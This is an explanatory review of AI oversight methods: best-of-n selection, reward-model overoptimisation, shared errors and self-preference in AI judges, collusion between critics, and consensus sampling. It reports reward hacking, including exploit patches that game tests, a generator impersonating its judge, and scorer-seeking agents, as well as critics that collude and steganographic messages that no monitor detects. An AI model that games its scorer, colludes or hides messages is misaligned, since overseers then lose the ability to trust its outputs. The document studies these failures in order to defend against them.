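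Weak checks explain part of this. The judge model's verdicts on single claims barely distinguished right candidates from wrong ones, scoring 0.50 to 0.54 on an index where 0.5 means no information. Its verdicts on complete answers scored 0.61 to 0.72, although the method is meant for cases where such verdicts are unreliable. The method would probably do better on work where simple checks are accurate, such as looking up a quotation or running a test.

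Selection alone also could not have fixed many of the failures. On the set with the hardest questions, majority vote was wrong on 1,333 of 2,000, and for 706 of those none of the 16 candidates was right. A perfect selector would have got the other 627 right, a gain of about 31 percentage points over majority vote, but the method gained only 0.4.

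## What goes wrong when outputs are optimised for the selector's score?

A selector has access only to a proxy score, and the candidate with the highest score is usually worse than its score suggests. A candidate can score highly because it is good or because the scorer overrated it, so picking the highest score favours overrated candidates as well as good ones.

Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent error, where quality and error each follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Quality and error then contribute equally to differences in score, so on average half of the winner's lead is error. In the last column of the table, one candidate in 1,000 also exploits a flaw in the scorer and scores 10, although its true quality is −5.

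| Candidates | Winner's average score | Winner's true quality | Best true quality in the pool | Winner's true quality with rare exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 | −2.3 |

When no candidates are exploits, adding more keeps improving the winner, although its true quality falls further below its score. When exploits are possible, a pool of 1,000 candidates has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and an exploit always wins if there is one. In the online shop, an exploit might be a patch that recognises the test suite's own orders and handles only those correctly. **Overoptimisation** means pushing the proxy score so far that true quality falls.

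### The gold reward model experiment

To find out where true quality starts to fall, researchers would have to ask people to rate outputs at every stage, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as true quality. The experiment had three steps:

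1. The gold model compared pairs of outputs from a GPT-3 generator, which produced 100,000 labels.
2. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels.
3. They optimised outputs for the proxy's score, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

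The researchers measured the amount of optimisation by **KL divergence**, which describes how far the optimised system has moved from the original generator. For each output of the optimised system, take the ratio of its new probability to its original one. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of that ratio, and it is 0 if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it is at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

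This limit is about 2.5 at n = 32, so a typical chosen output is about 12 times as likely as it was before selection. The limit rises to 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10 at n = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues, like other researchers before them, treated this formula as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that it is only an upper bound. If a generator has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, however large n is. The formula is close to exact when the generator rarely writes the same thing twice, as with long texts.

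With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly overoptimisation reduces them. Their values depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, best-of-n would peak at a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 candidates, with a gold score of 1.25. Halving β would double the peak score and move the peak to about 200 billion candidates.

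The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it accurately predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to outputs drifting away from the kind on which the proxy learned to predict quality. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping. Random scoring error of the kind in the table can't explain the fall, because true quality would keep rising if that were the only error.

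The experiment leaves out the mistakes people make when they rate outputs. Its models were also too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for models that can. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits training that uses people's preferences directly, without a separate reward model.

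How much optimisation is worthwhile also depends on how much data the proxy learned from. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for this, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They assume that output quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If K is the KL divergence and m is roughly the number of comparisons relevant to a request, true quality can rise by at most

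σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2m))).

With 300 relevant comparisons, this limit stops rising once K reaches about 6.4. With 3,000, it stops rising at 8.7, and the greatest possible gain is only 17% larger, so more data helps, but very slowly. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a curve of this general shape explained 97 to 99% of the variation.

### Why training presses harder than choosing once

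Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as it is in a single sample. If a generator writes an exploit once in a million attempts, best-of-32 will return it at most 32 times in a million. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each round of training starts from the result of the last one. If an exploit begins at one output in 1,000 and every round doubles its odds, it makes up about half of all outputs after ten rounds. The generator will then produce variations on the exploit, and some may score even higher.

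In Gao and colleagues' experiments, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps under reinforcement learning, but only with the logarithm of n under best-of-n. Reinforcement learning also needed a larger divergence for the same gains, and it eventually reached a higher gold score. So the same divergence doesn't mean the same optimisation pressure under both methods. Training is more dangerous because it can easily reach a much larger divergence.

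In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained small models on verdicts from an AI judge that had no answer key. The judge's approval rate on grade-school mathematics rose from 72% to 94%, while the models' accuracy stayed at 20%. Zhou had suppressed the models' reasoning, which left many wrong answers that the judge could mistakenly approve. But other judges accepted many of the same errors, so the models had learned more than the quirks of a single judge.

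Some exploits are crude. In the debate-training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the generator trained without a critic impersonated the judge in comments it inserted, or declared that the problem was flawed. More capable systems can also study the scorer. METR found that the agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident seemed driven by interest in how they were scored.

### Wrong answers that convince people

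If a reward model learns people's blind spots, a generator that exploits the reward model may also fool people. Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found that the training texts were mostly missing in the reading task. The programming task is better evidence because it didn't depend on those texts.

In that task, the researchers replaced the reward model with a simple rule that gave a program full reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because the students who would judge the programs mostly wrote a few simple tests of their own. The rule's results matched the students' verdicts almost as well as the students' verdicts matched each other.

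After training, the model's programs were hardly more likely to be correct, but the students approved 47.9% of the wrong ones, up from 29.6%. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it. The wrong programs were also harder to read after training, with more complicated logic and fewer separate functions, so the students had to rely more on their tests. One program from the trained model passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests but passed all the tests its evaluator wrote. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, and its error was easy to find.

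There were only ten students, and the increase in their errors was barely statistically significant. The reward was also unusually easy to satisfy. When Wen and colleagues rewarded full correctness instead, the model misled people far less often. They also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It almost perfectly recognised a model trained to sabotage code, but did little better than chance on their own model. Detectors that work on deliberate deception may therefore miss errors that training has made convincing by accident.

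*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In shopping conversations, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. This shows a change in the model's language but doesn't measure how many people it fooled. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that raters tend to prefer answers that match a user's beliefs, which would reward flattery even if the reward model made no mistakes.

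RLHF doesn't always have this effect, as Chandna and colleagues' corrected rerun of the reading task showed. The outcome seems to depend heavily on whether the errors that matter can affect the reward.

### Stronger judges and fresh judges

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of examples is a poor guide to how well it will train a generator, which makes it harder to fix the problem by choosing a better judge. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained creative-writing models with two kinds of AI judge: those that reasoned before answering and those that answered immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed examples, but the judges that answered immediately produced better writing models in seven of eight comparisons, according to a larger AI evaluator. This may be because the fixed examples don't include the kinds of outputs a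 generator learns to write when it is trained to raise the judge's score.

The two kinds of judge had also been trained differently, and a smaller check with another evaluator was inconclusive. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports contrary evidence. When a much larger model scored the generators, those trained with small reasoning judges peaked higher and declined less than those trained with non-reasoning judges. They still declined, even as their scores from the training judge became very high. Larger judges helped in Raychev and colleagues' experiments, consistent with the 2022 results.

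Developers can also retrain the judge on the generator's latest outputs. Under Gao and colleagues' curve, splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, each with a fresh judge, adds βd ln k to the final gold score, so each extra round adds less than the one before. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which the researchers didn't test. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining slows overoptimisation but brings smaller gains each time.

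Fixing individual exploits is less promising. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models got higher scores from a small AI judge by writing very long replies, repeating earlier lines and asking needless questions. The researchers filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward based on length, and the models found others. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that the researchers hadn't used in training.

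### Penalising uncertainty

A selector can also penalise uncertain scores. One way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models, called an **ensemble**, and measure how much they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes two ways to use the disagreement: take the lowest score, or subtract a multiple of the scores' variance from their average.

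Suppose three reward models give patch B scores of 3, 3 and 3, and give an exploit 6, 5 and 1. Selecting by average score picks the exploit, 4 to 3. Selecting by lowest score picks patch B, 3 to 1. Subtracting half the variance from each average also picks patch B, because it stays at 3 while the exploit drops to about 1.7.

Ensembles help only if at least one member detects the problem. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) cites Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that ensembles did better when each member was pretrained separately. Even that may not be enough. When Zhou required judges from three model families to agree, they still accepted 55% of the errors that training had produced. Ensembles also take more memory and computation, and *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) argues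 for uncertainty estimates that need less of both.

### Pessimistic selection

With a single scorer, a selector can still limit how much it trusts very high scores. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, first analyse why best-of-n deteriorates. Let ε² be the scorer's average squared error on the generator's ordinary outputs, and let C measure how rarely the generator writes good ones. If each attempt is right with probability p and the aim is a right answer, C is 1/p. Leaving out constants and logarithms, with quality on a scale from 0 to 1, best-of-n falls short of the ideal by at most

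C/n + ε√n.

As n grows, the first term shrinks because the pool is more likely to contain a good output. The second term grows because the pool also contains more rare outputs, which a scorer can badly misjudge even if its average error is small. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases this growth makes best-of-n perform worse as n increases.

Their alternative, **pessimistic selection**, works as follows:

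1. Draw n candidates and score them.
2. Find the cut-off λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over the candidates is 1. Here β sets the level of caution and has nothing to do with the β in Gao and colleagues' curves.
3. Draw new candidates and go through them in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to max(0, (score − λ)/β). Return the first one accepted, or one more random draw if all n are rejected.

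Suppose ordinary candidates score 5 out of 10 and one in 1,000 is an exploit that scores 10. With 5,000 candidates, best-of-n returns an exploit more than 99% of the time. Pessimistic selection with β = 1 returns one about 0.6% of the time, and adding candidates doesn't change that. With β = 0.1, it returns one about 5% of the time. But it would return a brilliant answer that scores 10 and appears once in 1,000 attempts just as rarely, because it uses only the score to tell candidates apart.

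For any fixed β and large enough n, the guarantee limits the average shortfall to a constant times

ε√C + βC + ε²/β.

Setting β to ε/√C reduces this to a multiple of ε√C, and no method can guarantee much better from the same information. But developers usually don't know ε and C, which they need to choose that β. The guarantee is also weak on hard tasks. With ε = 0.1, ε√C is 0.22 if the generator is right 20% of the time, but if it is right 1% of the time, ε√C is 1, which is too large to rule anything out on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee also concerns average quality, so it doesn't limit how often the rule returns something harmful.

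Huang and colleagues tested the rule on mathematics and exam questions with a small generator, Phi-3-Mini, and four reward models. On grade-school mathematics with the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while pessimistic selection raised it by 0.9%. Pessimistic selection had the higher average in 8 of the 12 combinations of task and reward model, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured pessimistic selection, because the researchers used the best β for it but didn't look for the best n for best-of-n. The results support pessimistic selection more as protection against choosing too large an n than as a way to get better answers.

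### How far researchers trust the fixes

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and co-wrote the original debate proposal, thinks that no current fix is dependable. In lectures that Christiano and Wiblin published in November 2026, he calls the fixes "promising but partial" and says that developers may need to slow down or stop. He worries that training produces models that pursue high scores, and that penalising cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. In Patel's summary (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he is less pessimistic about the short term. He expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

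Google DeepMind's debate training gives more reason for hope. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the critic kept the generator accurate and the judge's performance stable, whereas without a critic the judge became steadily worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. This is direct evidence that a training method can reduce overoptimisation without a stronger judge, though only on mathematics. It doesn't contradict Christiano, whose doubts are mainly about far more capable systems.

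## What if the checking system shares the errors of the system it checks?

A second checker helps only if it catches flaws that the first one misses. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of flaws. If their misses are independent, only 0.1% of flaws get past all three. Now suppose that half of each checker's misses come from a shared blind spot, which covers 5% of flaws, and the rest are independent. About 5% of flaws then get past all three, fifty times as many as before. Adding the second checker cuts the misses from 10% to about 5.3%, and adding a third cuts them only to about 5%.

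A checker's blind spot does more harm when the generator shares it, because the generator has already avoided most of the flaws it can recognise. Suppose a task offers 100 chances to make a mistake, 5 of them in the shared blind spot. The generator avoids 90 of the other 95 mistakes and none of the 5, so its work contains 10 flaws. If researchers planted all 100 mistakes as a test, a checker with the same blind spot but otherwise independent errors might catch 90 of them. The same checker would miss, on average, more than half of the 10 flaws in the generator's work.

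### How often models make the same mistakes

Two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are right. To separate shared error from shared correctness, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong option. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards:

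| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong option, if chosen at random | Same wrong option, measured average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 13% | 42% |

On Helm, one model from Google and one from a company called Writer chose the same wrong option 99.87% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

Models from the same company agreed on errors more often than models from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed on errors more often. According to the study's regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on errors more often than two average models, by 13.5 points on Helm and 5 on Hugging Face.

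Two things could inflate these figures. First, the random baseline assumes that a model that errs is equally likely to pick any wrong option, but a common misconception can lead unrelated models to pick the same one. This matters little to an overseer, who is misled whatever the cause of the shared error. Mistakes in the answer key are a more serious problem, because two models that both give the true answer are then counted as sharing an error. This would affect accurate models most, since they make few real errors.

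An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions. On 160 of them, every model was wrong, and sometimes all 37 chose the same wrong option. If each model had independently missed 60% of the questions, the chance of even one question being missed by all 37 would have been below 1 in 10,000.

Newer results are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time.

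At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper takes as a sign that the group "knows" the answers. But on questions with four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right about 98.7% of the time, so this figure alone is weak evidence of knowledge.

### Judges that favour similar models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models with a score they call CAPA:

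κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the models choose the same option if each chooses according to the probabilities it assigns. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. Suppose both models are right on 80% of four-option questions. By chance, both would be right on 64% and choose the same wrong option on 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is 0.28. A κ of 0 means they agree no more often than unrelated models with the same accuracies would.

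CAPA therefore doesn't count accurate models as similar just for being right, or count two different wrong answers as agreement. It is still broader than the measure Kim and colleagues used, because it also rises when two models get the same questions right more often than expected by chance.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge, without an answer key, free-text answers from 39 models. Each judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. The higher marks were partly deserved, because the more accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine.

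In one example, Qwen2.5-72B was the judge and marked 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

Shared errors can produce this pattern even if the judge has no bias toward similar models. A judge with no answer key will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers as the key for grading others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. This is discouraging for overseeing stronger systems, though these judges saw no critiques or arguments that might have changed their verdicts.

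Goel and colleagues also found that errors grow more alike as models improve. They found this by sorting 130 models into five groups by accuracy and comparing each model with models in its group from other developers. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the main explanation. If the trend has continued, AI checkers are becoming less independent as people come to rely on them more. But all 130 models date from before February 2025, and the tests used only multiple-choice questions.

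### Judges of their own answers

A model judging its own work is the extreme case of similarity. Researchers call a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs **self-preference**. This tendency is hard to measure because a judge that picks its own answer may be right to do so.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank a judge gives its own answer to a medical question with the rank a panel of other models gives the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the panel did, even after the researchers controlled for answer order and how generously each judge scored. Removing the scoring rubric did not weaken the effect. Telling judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8% rather than increasing it, so hiding the names offers little protection. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) finds that such labels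 can shift verdicts in either direction.

The panel could be wrong, and a judge that overrates its own answer may lack the knowledge to detect the mistake. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a way to separate this lack of knowledge from self-preference. The method replaces the judge's own wrong answer with a wrong answer to the same question from another model of similar ability, and measures how much less often the judge prefers the replacement. Suppose a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a right one 40% of the time, and the other model's wrong answer 35% of the time. Self-preference accounts for 5 of the 40 percentage points, and the judge's difficulty with the question accounts for the other 35.

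The overseer gets a wrong verdict 40% of the time in either case, but the remedy depends on the cause. Switching to another judge fixes 5 of those 40 percentage points. It fixes the other 35 only if the new judge knows something the first one didn't.

A judge from the same family as the generator may be too similar to check it reliably. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies panels in which no judge scores its own outputs, and cites earlier findings that judges favour models from their own family even when they follow a rubric. It also cites work linking self-preference to how predictable the text is to the judge, which would help explain why the bias extends to similar models.

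### How collusion differs from shared error

A critic that shares the generator's blind spot fails to detect the resulting flaw. In **collusion**, the critic detects the flaw but does not report it, cooperating with the generator against the overseer. Using a critic with different knowledge helps with shared blind spots, while addressing collusion requires different incentives and fewer chances for the two systems to coordinate.

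Shared error and deliberate deception can be hard to tell apart from outside. For example, METR's AI analysts described the Hugging Face attack too charitably. Shared error could easily have been the cause, but the investigators weren't sure they would have noticed deliberate deception.

If advanced AI systems would always collude, using one to check another would be pointless. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that collusion is fragile and that developers can arrange systems to prevent it. His restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adds restricted communication to the original conditions:

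| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| Collusion works even if some systems refuse to join | One refusal is enough to defeat it |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
| Free communication | Restricted communication |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | One-off decisions that others mostly can't observe |
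| Every system knows these circumstances | Systems lack this shared knowledge |

Drexler notes that developers have ordinary reasons to choose the right-hand column. Critics with different training find more flaws, and rewarding them for exposing faults gives each one a reason not to collude. A fixed model that keeps no memory between problems gives more consistent results, and it also can't later reward another system for staying silent. Drexler's later open agency proposal relies on this kind of diversity.

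Suppose ten critics all notice a dangerous flaw, and each has an independent 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 89%. If the ten are copies that always act alike, the chance stays at 20%. So Drexler's argument, like the case for using several checkers, depends on independence. The finding that models increasingly share mistakes is a reason for concern, although models that make the same mistakes on exams don't necessarily have the same tendency to collude.

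The overseer also has to recognise the honest report. If each of the ten critics independently raises a false objection to 10% of flawless work, about 65% of flawless work will draw at least one false objection. A lone objection is therefore weak evidence of a flaw unless the overseer can check it.

### Replies to Drexler

In a 2022 review of alignment proposals, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised Drexler's wider plan to divide AI work among specialised services. He argued that either the services will be too weak to matter, or one of them will be capable enough to pose the whole alignment problem by itself. He also expected others to build undivided systems that would cause a catastrophe before people using the limited services could prevent it. Soares wrote this as a reply to an imagined Drexler and warned that he might be misrepresenting the proposals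 he discussed.

The first objection doesn't answer the argument about collusion, which concerns only whether the systems would cooperate, even if all of them are superintelligent. The second objection is a serious problem for the plan even if Drexler is right about collusion, because a well-designed group of systems can't control one that somebody else runs without such checks.

Other critics answer the collusion argument by saying that systems far more capable than their overseers will find a way to cooperate if all of them would gain from it, even without shared goals. According to *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, the systems could establish trust by inspecting each other's code, or coordinate without contact by each working out what the others will decide.

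Drexler anticipated a version of the second idea. He replies that systems able to infer that others like themselves exist would also infer that very different systems exist too, including adversarial judges and competitors. They would therefore conclude that joint deception was too risky or impossible.

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let r be what a critic gains by reporting a flaw, G what it gains if the collusion succeeds, and q the chance that every other critic stays silent. Silence is the better choice only if

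q × G > r.

With nine other critics, each independently silent 90% of the time, q is 39%, so G must be more than about 2.6 times r. Adding critics lowers q further. But a system with goals beyond its task might value G thousands of times more than r, and systems that reason alike might be nearly certain of each other's silence. Drexler's argument therefore seems strong for systems with narrow goals and different histories, and much weaker for similar systems with far-reaching goals. A debate between two copies of one model depends almost entirely on their opposed rewards, because there are only two systems and they share the same history.

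Drexler and his critics argue from incentives, not experiments. The Hugging Face incident showed that current agents can coordinate through a message board, which supports Drexler's emphasis on restricting communication. But those agents were working towards a common end, and none had the job of exposing the others.

### What makes a checker usefully different

Even a checker from another developer can share many of the errors of the system it checks. In the regression by Kim and colleagues, typical Hugging Face models from different companies and with different architectures still chose the same wrong option about 40% of the time, roughly three times the rate expected by chance. Zhou also found that judges from three model families often accepted the same errors.

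Different training can give a checker different knowledge. Goel and colleagues tested this by training strong models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of small models and 15 language tasks. The weak models had already been trained for each task and averaged 79.2% accuracy. The strong models improved from 75.1% to 82.5%, and they gained most on tasks where their mistakes had differed most from the weak models' mistakes. Much of this relationship reflected the accuracy gap between the two models. Controlling for that gap weakened the correlation between similarity of mistakes and improvement from −0.85 to −0.35.

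Goel and colleagues also looked at questions that the weak supervisor got right but a strong model got wrong even after training on the correct labels. Strong models trained on the supervisor's labels answered 42.2% of these questions correctly. The researchers attribute this to knowledge passed on by the supervisor, though some of the answers could have been right by chance.

A checker can also have different information from the system it checks. OpenAI's code reviewer has access to the whole code base, and the Rethlas verifier never receives the generator's earlier reasoning. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* likewise recommends better models or grounding (basing answers on source documents) over taking a vote.

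Running the code gives evidence that doesn't depend on any model's beliefs. Even if every model in a panel believes patch B is correct, two simultaneous requests will still produce two discounts. But the test helps only if somebody thinks to run it, and a model that writes its own tests may leave out the same case it overlooked in the code.

Even a mediocre checker can be valuable if its errors differ from those of the other checkers. The three checkers at the start of this section all missed the same 5% of flaws. A fourth with the same blind spot would leave that figure at 5%, even if it caught everything else, but a set of tests that misses 40% of all flaws, independently of the blind spot, would cut it to 2%.

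Before paying for more checkers, developers can estimate how much the checkers' errors overlap by giving them all the same 200 known flaws and counting how many every checker misses. With three checkers that each miss 10%, all three would miss an average of 0.2 flaws if their errors were independent, but about 10 if they share the blind spot. Developers should take the known flaws from the generator's own past mistakes where possible, because flaws planted by people may lie outside the blind spot and make the checkers look more independent than they are.

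## What can selection guarantee about safety?

A selector can return better outputs on average without being safer. Suppose an online shop merges 1,000 patches a year. A new selector raises the number that work from 700 to 950, but the number that leak customers' card details also rises, from one to three, because the leaky patches pass every test. A safety guarantee therefore has to limit the chance of harm directly, including harms that the selector's score doesn't measure.

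### Two limits on any selector

A selector can't return a safe output if every candidate is harmful, just as it can't return a right answer if every candidate is wrong. Its only safe option is then to abstain. A selector that always abstains is safe but useless, so a safety guarantee means little without a figure for how often the selector answers. Developers also can't rely on the generator to abstain. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a paper on medical questions, cites evidence that leading models almost never abstain when they should, and that training them to reason makes this worse.

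The second limit is that some flaws don't show in the output. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives the example of **steganography**, hiding a secret message in ordinary-looking text or images. A model normally makes many random choices as it generates output. A steganographic model uses a secret key and the message to determine those choices, which still look random to anyone without the key. For some schemes, researchers have proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that no efficient test lacking the key can distinguish the result from ordinary output. A more intelligent critic wouldn't help, and it is hard to see how a debate could settle whether an image contains a secret message.

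Kalai and colleagues make a similar claim about vulnerabilities planted in code, citing Fred Cohen's 1987 work on computer viruses. This limit seems weaker in practice. Cohen's result rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, but a selector could reject any program it can't analyse. Hidden messages are harder to deal with. Rewriting a text often destroys them, but some ways of hiding them survive it.

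### How consensus sampling works

**Consensus sampling** gets around the second limit by using information that isn't in the output, namely how likely each of several models was to produce it. If two models independently write the same thing and one of them is malicious, the other would have written it anyway. Exact matches are rare in long texts, so the method compares probabilities instead. It needs k models, a number s of them that the developer assumes are safe (without knowing which), and a maximum number of attempts R:

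1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Work out the probability that each of the k models gives to that output.
3. Accept the output with probability (mean of the s smallest probabilities) / (mean of all k probabilities).
4. If the output is rejected, start again. Abstain after R rejections.

Take three models, two of them assumed safe, and five attempts. There are two harmless outputs, A and B, and a harmful one, U. The third model always writes U:

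| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Chance of drawing it | Chance of accepting it once drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0 | 30.0% | 0.200 / 0.300 = 66.7% |
| B | 0.499 | 0.599 | 0 | 36.6% | 0.2495 / 0.366 = 68.2% |
| U | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 33.4% | 0.001 / 0.334 = 0.3% |

Each attempt returns A 20% of the time, B about 25% and U 0.1%, and otherwise fails. With up to five attempts, the method returns U about 0.2% of the time and abstains about 5% of the time. Picking a model at random and using its output would return U 33% of the time.

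### Why the risk is bounded

Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of returning a harmful output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The proof is short:

1. In one attempt, the chance of drawing an output is the mean of all k probabilities. Multiplying by the chance of accepting it leaves the mean of the s smallest probabilities.
2. Now take the s models that are least likely to write something harmful. For any given output, the mean of their probabilities can't be lower than the mean of the s smallest.
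3. Adding this up over all harmful outputs shows that one attempt returns something harmful with a probability no higher than the average risk of those s models.
4. There are at most R attempts, so the total is at most R times that average.

In the example the bound is 5 × 0.1% = 0.5%, and the actual risk is less than half of that. The proof works for any set of outputs and doesn't depend on a definition of harm, so it covers hidden messages and planted vulnerabilities that nobody could recognise. The bound holds however badly the other k − s models behave.

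The method's safety depends on s being right. If a second copy of model 3 replaces model 2, the only output that two models support is U, and the method returns it 97% of the time, compared with 67% for picking a model at random. So when most of the models share a flaw, as the evidence on similar models suggests they might, consensus makes the flawed output more likely. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model) than against jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training), because an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models, whereas some jailbreaks work on many models at once.

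They also ran a small test with images. Two sources were ordinary samples from the same image model. A third used that model to hide a 67-bit card number in each picture, and a decoder with the key recovered the number every time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned a doctored image. It abstained on 37% of prompts when allowed one attempt and on none when allowed four. But the two safe sources were the same model, so their probabilities always matched, and the third gave all its probability to a single image, which made that image easy to reject. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of doctored images could be as high as 12%. They describe the experiment as a sanity check, and it shows little about how the method would perform with models from different developers.

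### Overlap between safe models

Two safe models can both give good answers and still rarely give the same ones. Their **overlap** is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they never write the same thing. In the example it is 0.4 + 0.499 + 0.001 = 0.9. With three models, two of them safe, the chance of abstaining is at most

(1 − overlap/2)^R.

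With R = 5, this is 5% at an overlap of 0.9 and 59% at an overlap of 0.2. At the lower overlap, getting it below 1% takes 44 attempts, which raises the bound on risk to 44 times the safe models' average.

Long texts make this much worse. Suppose two safe models each write a text with 1,000 points at which two phrasings are equally good. At each point, independently, one model chooses the first phrasing half the time and the other chooses it 60% of the time. No reader would notice the difference, but the overlap between the models' output distributions is only about 0.14%. If the third model never writes any of the same texts, consensus sampling with five attempts will abstain more than 99% of the time. Real models overlap more than this, since a model that starts with one convention tends to keep to it. Still, Kalai and colleagues call low overlap a crucial limitation, and earlier experiments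 found very little overlap even between models trained in the same way.

There are a few proposed ways to increase the overlap between models' answers. Several large models could each write a short hint for a small, trusted model, which then writes the answer. Or the small model could write freely while the large ones only decide whether its answer is valid. Short, tightly specified answers, such as a yes or no or a chemical formula, already overlap well. For now, the method seems suited to decisions such as whether to merge a patch, but not to writing the patch.

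More attempts do little harm when overlap is high. In the example, even with unlimited attempts, the method would return U only 0.22% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other rule can improve on the method's trade-off between abstention and worst-case risk, so a better algorithm can't make up for models that barely overlap.

### Repeated use

The guarantee applies to one answer at a time. If each answer has a 0.2% risk of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 1,000 is about 86%. The method is useful against serious harms, then, only if the safe models are extremely unlikely to cause them. Kalai and colleagues think this is realistic for deliberate sabotage, which a safe model should almost never commit by accident.

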